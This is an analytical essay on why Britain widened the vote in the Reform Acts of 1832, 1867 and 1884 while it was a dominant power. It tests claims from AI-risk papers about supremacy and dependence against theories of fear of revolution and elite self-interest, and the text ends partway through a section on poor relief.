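# Why Britain Widened the Vote at the Height of Its Power, and What That Shows About Dominant Democracies

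## The Reform Acts, British supremacy and the claims they are set against

The Reform Acts are the laws of 1832, 1867 and 1884 by which the British Parliament widened the franchise, the legal right to vote in parliamentary elections. Before the first Act, about one adult man in eight could vote; after the third, more than half could. The first two Acts also moved House of Commons seats from small places to larger ones, as did a separate Act in 1885. Scotland and Ireland had their own versions in 1832 and 1868. Parliament did not introduce universal suffrage for men until 1918, or give women the vote on equal terms until 1928.

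Parliament widened the vote in the decades when Britain had the strongest navy in the world and more industry per head than any other country. No foreign power could dictate its constitution. Two general claims about political power bear on these reforms. One would lead us to expect the opposite, and the other to expect reform only under a certain condition. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently made versions of both, but the claims are about states, so we can test them against older evidence.

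### The two claims

The claim about supremacy is that a state with no serious rival abroad tends to concentrate power at home. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against a race to build artificial superintelligence, argues, for example, that if such a system gave the United States a decisive military advantage over other states, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else in the country. A successful coup would become far more likely, and the survival of liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill of those few. The argument depends on a weapon that works as well against fellow citizens as against foreigners.

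A looser version of the claim does not depend on such a weapon. On this version, rulers who face no foreign threat have less reason to keep their own people loyal, and they can spend on control at home what they would otherwise spend on defence.

The claim about dependence is that rulers grant and maintain political rights only while they need the ruled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on the slow loss of human influence as AI takes over more work, names three things that citizens contribute to a state: tax revenue, the security apparatus and the legal system. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has to look after their skills and productivity. If machines produced most of the output, the government would rely on the machines and their profits instead, and would lose one reason to take citizens seriously. The paper's real-world example is the rentier state, which lives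 on income from a resource such as oil and has less need to tax its people.

A counterexample to the claim about supremacy would be a state that held a clear lead over its rivals for a long time and, while the lead lasted, gave more of its people a real say in who governed. The say has to be real because a government can extend the vote and still keep the decisions to itself, as Napoleon III's did in France. One such state would show that the tendency can fail, without refuting it, and the useful question would then be why it failed there.

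A counterexample to the claim about dependence is harder to find. The words "only while" make need a necessary condition for rights but leave open whether it is sufficient. A counterexample would therefore be a case where rulers granted or preserved rights for people whose labour, taxes, military service, administrative work and obedience they did not need. Probably no large state of the time was in that position. Nineteenth-century Britain shut out many groups that its rulers needed, but this does not contradict the claim.

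Britain depended on its own people's work and money even for the fleet that made it supreme. In 1889 the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, asked the House of Lords to approve £21.5 million for seventy new warships. UK Parliament's *Naval Defence Bill*, the record of the debate, records him explaining that the royal dockyards would build thirty-eight of them and private firms the other thirty-two, and that a shortage of works able to make heavy guns had held the navy back until then. The money had to come through the House of Commons, which another speaker in the debate called "the special guardian of the public purse". Outside London, unpaid magistrates and parish officers did much of the daily work of governing. Without the cooperation of shipwrights, taxpayers and magistrates, a ministry could not have maintained a navy or run much of the state.

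Britain therefore dominated other states while depending on its own population, and the case bears on the two claims differently. It may be a counterexample to the claim about supremacy. It cannot refute the claim about dependence, because the condition that claim requires was always present. It does not confirm the claim either, since a constant factor cannot by itself explain why Parliament widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 but refused in the years between. The British record can still show how much dependence contributed to reform. The claim looks stronger if the timing of reform and the choice of new voters followed the government's needs. It looks less complete if party advantage or conviction determined them, though a defender could always reply that those motives mattered only because the government also needed its population.

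The evidence is also limited because Britain's supremacy abroad only partly translated into power at home. An ironclad could blockade a foreign port but was of little use against a crowd in Birmingham, though industrial wealth could pay for police and soldiers. The Acts therefore mainly test the looser version of the claim, and give much less evidence about the weapon that *The Manhattan Trap* describes.

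### How far ahead Britain was, and until when

The usual measure of industrial strength is a country's share of world manufacturing. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts the United Kingdom's share at 4.3 percent in 1800, 19.9 percent in 1860 and 22.9 percent in 1880. In 1880 the United States had 14.7 percent and Germany had 8.5 percent.

Shares of a world total, however, overstate the industrial strength of countries with many people. On the same figures China made 19.7 percent of the world's manufactures in 1860, almost as much as Britain, though it was not Britain's industrial equal. Output per head is a better comparison. Macmillan's *A History of Western Society* prints an index of it by the Swiss scholar P. Bairoch, in which Britain in 1900 stands at 100, with the warning that the data are "far from perfect". In 1830, two years before the first Act, Britain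 stood at 25, Belgium and the United States at 14 and France at 12. By 1860 Britain had reached 64, while Belgium stood at 28, the United States at 21 and China at 4.

Britain's lead was wider still at sea. In *Maintaining naval hegemony in the industrial age*, the historian John Beeler (2017) describes a Royal Navy that outmatched all its potential enemies combined from 1850 to 1889, in numbers and even more in quality. The change from wood to iron and armour helped Britain because its engineering and shipbuilding industries dominated the world. Salisbury's speech of 1889 indicates the standard ministers thought proper. He cited a maxim that the fleet should equal those of any two great powers combined, and he expected Britain to have 77 armoured battleships in 1894, against 48 for France, 40 for Germany, 27 for Russia and 19 for Italy. Britain would have outnumbered any pair except France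 and Germany, which would have had 88 together, but he thought that combination improbable. These were forecasts by a minister who wanted money, and he admitted that some of the French and German ships were small vessels fit only for coast defence.

Britain's lead narrowed at different times on different measures. Per head, its nearest competitors had begun to catch up proportionally by 1880, when Bairoch's index puts Britain at 87, Belgium at 43 and the United States at 38. The United States overtook Britain in total output between 1880 and 1900, as Britain's share fell to 18.5 percent and the American share rose to 23.6 percent. By 1913 the United States was ahead per head as well, and a separate series reproduced by Fordham University puts Germany's share of the world's industrial production that year at 17.7 percent and Britain's at 14.0 percent. Britain's naval lead lasted longer but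 became harder to keep from 1889, when, according to Beeler, an arms race began among several navies that lasted almost forty years.

By these dates, the Act of 1867 is the clearest case of reform under supremacy. Britain's industrial lead was then about as wide as it ever got, and no combination of navies could match the British one. In 1832 the industrial lead was real but more recent. The Act of 1884 came near the peak of Britain's share of world output, when competitors were already gaining, and five years before the great shipbuilding programme. A defender of the claim about supremacy would need Acts passed after Britain had plainly lost its industrial first place, and none of the three was.

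That defender can reasonably reply that the British felt less safe than they were. Beeler points out that after the country repealed the Corn Laws (duties on imported grain) and the Navigation Acts (rules that reserved trade for British ships), it came to depend on imported food and raw materials, and so on command of the sea, as it never had before. If rulers are restrained by fear of a rival rather than by the rival's actual strength, then a nervous Britain is a weaker counterexample than the ship counts suggest. This seems a fair point about the 1880s, but it is harder to apply to the Acts of 1832 and 1867 unless someone can show that fear of foreign navies influenced the decision to widen the vote.

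### Parliament before 1832

The House of Commons that passed the first Act was elected under rules that had not changed fundamentally for nearly two hundred years. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, count 489 English members from 244 constituencies, which were mainly counties and boroughs. The counties, or shires, returned between two and four members each, and a man needed landed property of a certain value to vote there. The boroughs were towns that had at some point received the right to send members, usually two. Most were market towns in the countryside, and local custom determined who could vote. The graduates of Oxford and Cambridge elected two members for each university.

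Many boroughs dated from the Middle Ages and had since emptied. Dunwich, on the Suffolk coast, was a prosperous port when it received its two members of Parliament in 1298. The sea then eroded the cliffs, and by the end of the eighteenth century seven of its eight medieval parishes were under water. In 1831 it had 232 inhabitants, of whom about 33 could vote, and it still elected two members. In such "rotten" boroughs a patron, typically a large local landowner, chose the members. Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield, by then large manufacturing towns, had no members of their own, and their inhabitants could vote only if they qualified in the surrounding county.

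Larger constituencies did have contested elections, and voters there could show some independence, although bribery was common. Members received no salary and had to own substantial property to stand, so the House consisted mostly of landowners and their sons, with some merchants and industrialists. They did not have to live in the places they represented, and most did not. Whigs and Tories were factions rather than parties in the modern sense. They had leaders and regular followers, but a member could vote against his leaders even on the questions those leaders cared about most. A reform bill therefore had to win over individual members, many of whom owed their seats to the arrangements it would abolish. Whig politicians had tried to pass one several times since the 1780s and failed.

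### What each Act changed

The Act of 1832, passed after more than a year of political crisis, replaced the boroughs' varying customs with a single rule. A man could vote in a borough if he occupied property worth £10 a year. In the counties, the Act added copyholders, who held land under the custom of a manor, and several groups of tenant farmers. Aidt and Franck describe the new voters as the "respectable" segments of the middle class, and the £10 requirement did exclude most working men. In a few boroughs where poorer men had voted by old custom, it denied the vote to those who came after them.

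The redistribution of seats was the larger shock. Fifty-six small boroughs lost both their members and thirty more lost one. Manufacturing towns gained seats, including two each for Manchester, Birmingham, Leeds and Sheffield. But the counties gained about as many seats as the new boroughs did, which made the redistribution much easier for landowners to accept than a simple transfer from country to town would have been.

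After that, the share of men who could vote barely changed for a generation. *Democratizing from Within* (Basu, Boix and colleagues, 2022) calculates the share of adult men with a vote at each major parliamentary division on the franchise. It was 17.4 percent for the 1832 Act and 19.4 percent in 1839, then fell slowly to 17.5 percent in 1861. Over roughly the same three decades, British industrial output per head rose two and a half times. The lack of change while Britain pulled away from its rivals could be read as some support for the claim about supremacy. Growing richer did not widen the franchise by itself, because that required a decision by Parliament.

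The second Reform Act, passed in 1867, introduced household suffrage in the boroughs, giving the vote to the male head of each household if he paid the rates, a local property tax. This condition would have excluded many tenants who "compounded", meaning that the landlord paid the rates and the tenant was not listed as a ratepayer. Parliament abolished compounding, and most of those tenants came onto the register. The Act also gave the vote to borough lodgers who paid at least £10 a year for their rooms. It lowered the property thresholds in the counties, but did not extend the vote nearly as far there.

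Basu and colleagues break down the Act's effect using estimates that the historian Charles Seymour published in 1915. In the boroughs, about 684,000 householders and only about 5,000 lodgers gained the vote. The counties added some 249,000 voters, of whom about 158,000 qualified through lower thresholds in the original bill, 56,000 through a cheaper copyhold qualification, and 35,000 through a cut in the occupier's threshold from £15 to £12. In all, there were about 938,000 new voters, nearly three-quarters of them in the towns, which brought the electorate to about 1.85 million out of 5.6 million men over twenty. The Act raised the share of men with the vote to 33 percent, whereas the bill the government first introduced would have raised it to 19.7 percent.

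Fewer seats moved than in 1832. Boroughs with two members and fewer than 10,000 people lost one member. Manchester, Liverpool, Birmingham and Leeds each gained a third member, but the counties got the largest share of the freed seats.

The second Act left an anomaly that was hard to defend, because a labourer who rented a cottage inside a borough could vote while his brother doing the same work in a village a mile away could not. In 1879 the Commons voted on a motion to extend the borough rules to the counties, which would have raised the share of men with the vote from 34.6 to 55.9 percent. The Act of 1884 made this change, giving county householders and lodgers the vote on borough terms. The chief gainers were farm workers and miners in pit villages. The Redistribution Act of 1885 then redrew the map more thoroughly than either earlier Act had. Towns with fewer than 15,000 people lost their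 separate members and became part of the surrounding counties, and most of the country was divided into single-member districts of more nearly equal size.

The table gives the electorate on either side of each Act, in the series of Basu and colleagues throughout.

| Act | Adult men with the vote just before | Just after | Main groups admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1832 | 11.8% | 17.4% | £10 householders in boroughs; copyholders and some tenant farmers in counties |
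| 1867 | 17.6% | 33.0% | Most male heads of household in boroughs; smaller property holders in counties |
| 1884 | 35.0% | about 55% | Male heads of household in counties |

Basu and colleagues write that the electorate roughly doubled with every generation. By their own figures, it roughly doubled with the 1867 Act, but grew by only about half with each of the other two.

These percentages are estimates. The series interpolates the number of men over twenty between censuses and adjusts the count of registered voters for men who held votes in more than one place. Basu and colleagues checked the results against the registers for England and Wales. The 1831 figure is the least certain, because the 1832 Act set up the first national system of registration. The historian John Cannon's separate count, which Aidt and Franck cite, is about 344,000 voters in England out of a population of almost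 13 million. If grown men made up about a quarter of the population, between 10 and 11 percent of them could vote, a little under the 11.8 in the table. After the 1884 Act, the share rose slowly without any new law, to 58.1 percent by 1906, so writers who use a later year to measure the Act's effect will report a higher number. Figures for the whole United Kingdom also differ, since Ireland had narrower rules until 1884. None of these differences changes the order of magnitude. More than four men in ten still had no vote after the third Act, and no woman could vote in parliamentary elections.

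Historians and political scientists disagree about why a Parliament elected by so few people kept extending the vote. One explanation is that elites wanted to prevent an uprising that they thought could succeed. Another is that parties and sections of the elite expected to gain seats, office or better policy. Others give more weight to liberal belief, arguing that enough politicians had come to think that the excluded men were fit to vote and that a wider electorate was right in itself. The fourth explanation, that the state offered representation in return for taxes and military service, is closest to the claim about dependence.

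## Fear of unrest as the explanation

A government that fears an uprising has less drastic ways to prevent one than giving up control of Parliament. It can cut taxes on the poor, spend more on relief, or promise to do both. Fear alone does not explain why the British elite conceded votes rather than money. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson proposed an explanation in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), and much of the later statistical research on the Reform Acts tests it.

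### Why a promise may not be enough

Acemoglu and Robinson imagine a country in which a rich elite governs and the poor majority has no vote. In most periods the poor cannot act together, and a revolt would gain them nothing. Occasionally an event such as a slump that throws many people out of work at once lets them act together for a while. Acemoglu and Robinson call the chance of this happening in any period q. If the poor revolt at that moment they win, but the fighting destroys part of the economy and they share what remains. The elite would lose everything, so it will make a concession if one would prevent a revolt.

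One concession the elite can offer is a transfer to the poor, funded by taxing the rich. But the elite decides again in the next period, and it has no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so they count on transfers only for as long as they can threaten revolt. Extending the vote solves this commitment problem because the poor majority then sets taxes itself, even when there is no threat of revolt. In the lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) describes this step as turning the power people briefly hold through their ability to revolt into power they hold by law.

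A simplified example shows when the vote is necessary. Suppose that the poor gain 1 in every period in which policy serves them, that they value a gain in the next period at 0.9 of the same gain now, and that a revolution is worth 5 to them in all. The vote brings them 1 in every period for ever, and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10. Transfers under threat bring 1 now and, in each later period, 1 with probability q. Their total value is

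1 + 9q.

If threats are rare, with q at 0.1, the transfers are worth 1.9. A revolution is worth 5, so the poor would rather revolt, and only the vote will stop them. If q is 0.6, the transfers are worth 6.4 and the elite can keep its monopoly of power. It can even pay less than the full amount, since about 0.78 in each dangerous period matches the value of a revolution. In this example, the elite has to extend the vote when q is below about 0.44.

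So a poor majority that can threaten often is less likely to get the vote than one that can threaten seldom, though most people would guess the opposite. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism persists, offers a different account. It assumes the threat soon passes and treats the welfare state, like the vote, as a way of making a concession last. Its model case is Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party he was trying to outbid. On that account, social insurance could serve the same purpose as the vote even where threats were rare. The contrast between Germany and Britain is also less clear than it looks. German men over twenty-five could vote for a national parliament after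 1870, but Acemoglu and Robinson discount this because the parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled the rural vote. If landlord control is a reason to discount a franchise, the British Act of 1832 should be partly discounted too.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) fixes a mistake in the original proof and amends the proposition that states when the elite extends the vote. The original proposition fails in the example above when q is 0.1. Suppose everyone expects the elite to grant the vote whenever a threat appears. If the elite offers only a transfer this once, the poor get 1 now and still expect the vote at the next threat, which is worth about 4.7 to them. The total of 5.7 is better than a revolution, so they accept. But the elite will then want to postpone reform every time, and if the poor expect that, the transfers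 are worth only 1.9 and they revolt. For any q between about 0.07 and 0.44 in this example, neither "always reform" nor "always pay" is stable, and in the consistent solution the elite sometimes extends the vote and sometimes pays a transfer.

The reason for preferring the vote to a promise still holds after the correction, but a rare threat is no longer certain to bring reform the first time it appears. This may fit Britain better, because neither the machine-breaking of 1811 to 1816 nor the Peterloo massacre of 1819, when cavalry charged a reform meeting in Manchester, brought anyone the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020) responds to the correction by treating reform as a matter of degree, which also suits Britain, since it widened the vote in stages.

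The basic model also assumes that nobody's behaviour depends on the past, so the poor cannot punish an elite for a broken promise. This makes the commitment problem more severe. Acemoglu's lectures relax the assumption. If the poor will revolt at the next opportunity after a betrayal, the elite can credibly promise some transfers in quiet periods too, and it can avoid reform in more cases. What it can promise is still limited, because the next opportunity may be a long way off.

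The model does not include other states. What the elite concedes depends on what the poor can do at home and how often they can do it, so a navy that outmatched every rival would change the result only if it made revolt harder. If the theory is right, British supremacy and British reform are compatible, because the restraint on rulers came from within Britain. The theory is also a narrow version of the claim about dependence, since the only cooperation it considers is obedience, which the elite needs most when people can withhold it together.

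### The crisis of 1830 to 1832

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers, who had neither land nor votes, broke threshing machines, burned ricks and demanded higher wages from tenant farmers. The riots spread across southern England through the winter and died down in the spring of 1831.

The Tories were still in office early in November 1830, when their prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, told the House of Lords that he would propose no reform of Parliament and would oppose anyone else's. Past Tense's *This week in London radical history* (2020) quotes the diary of the politician John Cam Hobhouse, who heard that evening that feeling was turning ugly among the working classes and that London shopkeepers were so alarmed they talked of arming themselves. Demonstrations for reform turned into riots. Wellington resigned within weeks, and Earl Grey formed the first ministry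 to favour reform in more than 25 years. It put down the labourers' rising by force, with tacit support from the Tories, and began drafting a bill that would not give labourers the vote.

The Commons approved the principle of the bill by 302 votes to 301 early on 23 March 1831. The government soon lost a vote on a detail, and Grey asked the king for a general election. The election became in effect a referendum on reform and gave the Whigs a solid majority. A new bill passed the Commons in July by 367 votes to 231, but the Lords rejected it on 7 October by 41 votes. Riots followed, the worst of them in Bristol, where crowds burned much of Queen Square.

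The government brought in a third bill in December. It survived its main test in the Lords in April 1832 by nine votes, but on 7 May a Tory amendment defeated the ministry. Grey asked William IV to create enough new peers to outvote the opposition. The king refused, Grey resigned, and Wellington tried to form a government. The unrest that broke out in the towns of the Midlands and the North is known as the Days of May. Wellington failed, Grey came back, and the king promised to create the peers. The Tory lords let the bill through rather than lose their majority in the House for good, and it passed on 4 June by 106 votes to 22.

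The order of events fits the threat-of-revolution theory fairly well, since the king gave way only after unrest had broken out in the towns. But the Lords gave way to a constitutional threat, the creation of enough new peers to outvote them. Fear of unrest can have influenced them only indirectly, through its effect on the king and on Grey.

Supporters of the theory often rely a good deal on Grey's own words. Acemoglu and Robinson quote a statement they say he made in 1831 "when introducing the electoral reform", in which he opposes universal suffrage and says that he is reforming to prevent revolution. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, traced the quotation and found that it combines two separate statements. The part about universal suffrage comes from a newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*. The rest comes from Grey's first speech as prime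 minister, on 22 November 1830, before any bill existed. He said in that speech, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution", and added that he meant to reform "to preserve, and not to overthrow".

Osborne argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change in the electoral system, including universal suffrage, and that he expected a moderate bill to make one unnecessary. The surrounding sentences support this reading, because Grey had just remarked that people who would reject such a bill "expect revolution and not reform". But in the same passage he also worried about "violent disturbance", and earlier in the speech he tied the people's confidence in Parliament to the safety of the country, so the question is not quite settled. He seems to have feared losing control of events, whether through an armed rising or in some other way. On either reading, the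 sentence is weaker evidence than economists have taken it to be.

A bigger difficulty is who received the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson note that in their model, enfranchising only some of the poor is no use, because unless the poor become the majority of voters, they cannot set taxes and the reform does not commit the elite to anything. The first Reform Act, in 1832, left more than four in five men without a vote, and the Swing labourers did not get it until 1884. The model in its strict form therefore does not describe the 1832 Act. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class could extend the model to gradual reform.

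A radical writer in the *Poor Man's Guardian* of 19 November 1831, which Osborne reprints, had already described how that would work, using a story in which a rich man represents the government and five of his creditors represent the middle class. The rich man owes twenty men a sovereign each. They have no legal means of making him pay, so they agree to pester him together until he does. He eventually offers five sovereigns, and the twenty might have expected to get five shillings each. Instead he pays in full the five who are strongest, cleverest and least in need of the money, and asks them to keep the other fifteen away from him.

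This is still an explanation from fear, but here the concession works by breaking up an alliance, so that the people left outside lose the allies who made them dangerous. The vote still has to be lasting, or the five would have no reason to change sides, but it does not have to reach the people who rioted. For 1832, this version seems to me to fit the facts much better than the model with only rich and poor. The Act of 1867, which gave working men a majority in the towns, is the better test of that original model.

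### Riots, petitions and votes for reform

Because the Swing riots were local, researchers can test whether people who lived near them behaved differently. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. They then compared this count with the share of each constituency's seats that Whigs and Radicals won in 1831, controlling for the share they had won in 1830. It helps that most of the riots happened between the two elections, and that most boroughs stood among the farms where the rioting took place.

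Aidt and Franck's simplest estimates imply that the riots account for about half of the rise in the reformers' average share of seats. But riots might have broken out where opinion was already moving towards reform. To isolate the effect of the riots, Aidt and Franck used each town's travel time from Sevenoaks, near the first outbreaks. Labourers rose when they saw or heard of others rising, and the news travelled by road, so travel time predicts how many riots a town had nearby. The method works if travel time affected the election only through the riots. Estimates made this way, and others that match similar constituencies, are two to five times as large as the simplest ones.

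The low estimate would account for the whole Whig gain. The high estimate would account for more than twice the actual gain, which is possible only if something else was pushing voters strongly the other way. Or it may be too high because distance from Sevenoaks also reflects other things, such as distance from London. The low estimate is safer, and two checks support it. The riots do not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them happened. Unmeasured differences between constituencies would also have to matter two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain away the simple estimate.

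Aidt and Franck's study is good evidence that fear turned voters and patrons to reform, which gave the bill its majority, but it is weaker evidence about why the bill was introduced. Aidt and Franck point out that Grey and the other Whig leaders had been committed to moderate reform long before the riots, partly from belief and partly because they expected the new voters to favour them.

The members who voted on 22 March, before that election, responded more to peaceful meetings and petitions in their constituencies than to violent unrest nearby. Aidt and Franck found this in their later study of the vote, which tested these influences against each other and against what each member personally stood to gain or lose under the bill. Among members of the same party, those from areas with urban violence were somewhat more likely to support the bill, but rural violence made no difference.

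The two studies are more compatible than they first seem. A voter in a market town could see the ricks burning, while his member usually lived elsewhere. But thousands of petitions reached members in the House itself. Petitions also showed members how much people cared about reform, without requiring them to believe that those people would fight for it. A defender of the threat-of-revolution theory could answer that a meeting of many thousands is always a little frightening, however orderly. That is true, but if peaceful meetings count as threats, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

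Aidt and Franck also calculate that the bill would have failed if any one of urban violence, petitions or self-interest had had no effect. But the bill had a majority of one, so two more votes against would have stopped it, and almost anything that influenced a few members was decisive. The relative size of the effects is more informative, and violence had a smaller effect than peaceful agitation.

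### Whether the danger was a bluff

The historian Joseph Hamburger argued in *James Mill and the Art of Revolution* (1963) that the danger of revolution in these years was largely a bluff. On his account, the philosopher James Mill and his radical allies wanted reform without bloodshed, and tried to get it by persuading ministers that bloodshed was near. In newspapers and private warnings to the government, they exaggerated the size and temper of the crowds. The known facts about the Days of May are at least consistent with this. Aidt and Franck cite some evidence that middle-class reformers such as the Birmingham Political Union supported, and perhaps organised, the disturbances together with groups of urban artisans.

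The usual reply is that a ruler acts on the danger he perceives, so a successful bluff works as well as a real threat. Aidt and Jensen (2011) formalize this reply in *Workers of the World, Unite!*. In their version of the model, the rich cannot tell whether a revolution is possible. They have only reports of unrest at home and revolutions abroad, and they extend the vote once these reports raise their estimate of the danger past a certain level.

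That level can be low. Suppose the rich have an income of 100 a year while they rule alone, 80 if they share the vote and nothing after a revolution. They use a discount factor of 0.9 and in ordinary times put the chance of revolution at 1 percent a year. Aidt and Jensen's formula then implies that they should concede as soon as they think this year's chance is above about 13 percent. An elite that believed revolution very unlikely could still reform out of fear, so Mill's friends would have needed to create only a modest doubt.

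If perception is what matters, though, the theory needs evidence of what people perceived. Speeches are poor evidence, because reformers had reason to exaggerate the danger and their opponents had reason to play it down. Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, looked instead at investors, who stood to lose money if they misjudged the danger. The British government borrowed by selling consols, bonds that paid 3 percent of their face value every year forever. When investors worried that a regime might not last to pay them, they offered less for its bonds, which raised the yield (the yearly payment divided by the price). A consol paying £3 a year yields 3.33 percent at a price of £90 and 4 percent at £75.

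At the height of the 1832 crisis, investors valued consols at 16.6 percent less than before it began. In the four years around the 1832 Act, the gap between the lowest and highest yield was 0.65 percentage points. Relative to the lowest yield, that swing was larger than in about 88 percent of four-year periods between 1825 and 1890. The gap was 0.31 points around the 1867 Act and 0.21 points around the 1884 Act, when the relative swing was smaller than in about three-quarters of those periods.

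Investors, then, took the danger of 1832 seriously, whether or not the radicals had manufactured it, but they did not think Britain was on the edge of collapse. British yields rose by about 20 percent from their lowest to their highest point, close to the figure for Belgium's reform of 1893, compared with 46 percent in Germany around the revolution of 1848. Some of the British rise may also have had foreign causes, since the four years measured include the 1830 revolutions in France and Belgium.

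Dasgupta and Ziblatt also identified when yields shifted sharply and checked those dates against the financial press. Riots, including the Swing riots, pushed yields up, but so did political deadlock, such as the defeat of a reform bill. Progress towards reform brought them down. Investors were alarmed partly by disagreement within the elite, which complicates the picture of a united elite facing a crowd.

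Bond yields fell after the government repressed the Chartists in the 1840s, as they had after it gave way in 1832. Investors thought either course made the country safer. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2000 model cannot account for this, because its elite can pay or reform but cannot repress. Once repression is an option, fear explains why a government had to respond to unrest, but to explain why it chose to extend the vote, we also need to know what it stood to lose by excluding people.

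For the 1884 Act, Acemoglu and Robinson cite one historian's remark about the importance of the "battle out of doors" that November, but bond investors saw little to worry about. For 1867, they point to a sharp economic downturn and the crowds in Hyde Park the summer before, and investors were moderately nervous. Judged by bond yields, fear explains each successive Act less well, although the 1867 Act added far more voters than the 1832 Act.

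Aidt and Jensen tested the theory across Europe from 1820 to 1938. Riots at home are a poor measure of threat, because whatever causes the riots may also cause the reform. They therefore used revolutions in other countries, which alarm an elite but do not arise from its own politics, and gave more weight to those nearby or in places with a related language. Nearby revolutions made extension of the vote more likely, whether they analysed the share of people with the vote or the timing of reforms. This held after they allowed for income, education, the growth of towns and other differences. They found some evidence that wars led to reform, but little that economic development did.

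The result suggests that fear of unrest probably mattered in reforms other than that of 1832. But the test isolates fear less well than it appears to, because a revolution in Paris could frighten a landowner in Sussex and also encourage a reformer in Leeds. Aidt and Jensen allow for countries learning from each other, but nobody can completely separate alarm from inspiration when the same news causes both.

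### Whether the vote calmed the towns

If the elite extended the vote to keep the peace through redistribution, both redistribution and peace should have followed. Acemoglu and Robinson report that inequality in England and Wales rose until about 1871 and then fell. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person has all the income, rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 in 1901. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927. The timing of the fall in inequality fits the theory. The tax figures are weaker evidence, because by 1927 Britain had been through a world war and given the vote to nearly all men and many women.

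There is better evidence that widening the vote reduced unrest. In *Ballot or Bullet*, Marcucci, Rohner and Saia (2023) searched more than 300,000 newspaper articles for reports of riots, tumults and similar disturbances in 184 English and Welsh boroughs in each month of 1868 and 1869. The 1867 Act had removed the £10 property requirement in these boroughs, so those with more houses just below £10 gained more voters, for reasons that had little to do with how unruly they were. Where the electorate doubled, the chance of a disturbance in a given month fell by more than 12 percentage points, or about half.

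Calm came after the general election of 1868, the first in which the new voters took part, rather than when the Act passed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, granting the vote should be enough to bring calm, since everyone understands at once what the majority will do with it. Marcucci and colleagues think that people waited to see whether they would really be able to vote, because the registration offices were struggling with the numbers. That explanation is reasonable, and it suggests that the people the Act was meant to satisfy did not yet see it as a credible commitment.

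They also found no increase in public spending within two years in the boroughs that gained the most voters, though that is a short time to expect one. Elections did become more competitive, more sitting members lost their seats, petitions to the Commons increased and local business picked up. Over that period, at least, unrest in the towns fell without the transfers that, in the theory, are the reason people want the vote.

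## The interests of parties and elites as the explanation

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite loses by extending the vote but accepts this because it would lose more in a revolution. But reform need not harm everyone who can already vote. Many voters before 1832 got little from the Parliament they helped to elect, and politicians who expected to win more seats under new rules had their own reason to change them. If enough voters and politicians stood to gain, Parliament could have widened the franchise without any threat from people who lacked the vote.

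### How existing voters can gain

In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue that politicians tend to buy votes with favours when few people can vote, and that widening the vote makes this too expensive. Their simplest example can be set in a country of 100 people, 50 of whom can vote. Everyone has £1, and the government can tax all of it. It can spend the whole £100 on a public good, such as clean water, which is worth £3 to each inhabitant, or give the money to anyone it chooses. Two parties compete for votes, and the second makes its offer after hearing the first party's offer.

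If the first party promises clean water, the second can offer slightly more than £3 each to 33 of the 50 voters, which uses up the £100. Those 33 prefer the cash, and the second party wins with about two-thirds of the vote. The other 17 voters and the 50 people without a vote each pay £1 and get nothing. Promising cash would not have helped the first party, because the second could have offered nothing to a few of the recipients and used the savings to outbid it for the rest.

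If all 100 people can vote, £100 buys only 33 votes, which is now a third of the total. The second party does better to promise clean water too, and everyone gets £3. The 17 neglected voters are £3 better off, and the 33 favoured ones lose almost nothing. A voter who did not know which group he would be in could expect about £2 under the narrow vote and £3 under the wide one, so he would support reform even if he cared nothing for the people it admitted.

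The result holds only if clean water is worth between £2 and £4 to each person. If it were worth less than £2, the 50 voters would do better to divide the £100 among themselves. If it were worth more than £4, offers of cash could not win a majority even among the 50, and they would get clean water without any reform.

In Lizzeri and Persico's full model, the existing voters no longer agree. Some are more attached to their party than others, and parties direct their favours at swing voters, those whom a promise can most easily sway. Swing voters lose from reform. If public goods are worth little, all the existing voters oppose reform. As public goods become more valuable, parties spend more on them and less on favours, until most existing voters receive no favours and would gain from a wider electorate. This majority cannot get more public goods, such as clean water, simply by voting for a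 party that offers them, because most of its members are too loyal to switch. A party that made the offer would lose more votes among swing voters than it gained from the majority.

Lizzeri and Persico assume that new voters lean towards neither party, which separates this motive from party advantage. In the basic version of their model, new voters are also harder to sway with favours than existing voters, which is questionable because a poor man may well sell his vote for less than a rich one. They show that the argument still works if the two groups are alike, and they suggest that an elite able to choose whom to admit would start with better-off people, which is roughly the order Parliament followed.

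People without the vote have no power in this model. They cannot refuse to pay the government, and the elite does not fear them. Extending the vote under these conditions would contradict the claim about dependence, because the elite would be granting rights to people who could not withhold anything.

### Clean water and poor relief

Sanitation is the main public good Lizzeri and Persico have in mind. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29, more than ten years below the national figure, and a cholera epidemic killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Wealthy townspeople could not escape diseases that spread from poor districts. The old town corporations, many of which chose their own members, did little about sanitation, and some leased town land cheaply to their own councillors. An Act of 1835 replaced them with councils elected mainly by ratepayers. Joseph Parkes,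 secretary of the commission whose report led to the Act, called municipal reform "the steam engine for the Mill built by Parliamentary Reform".

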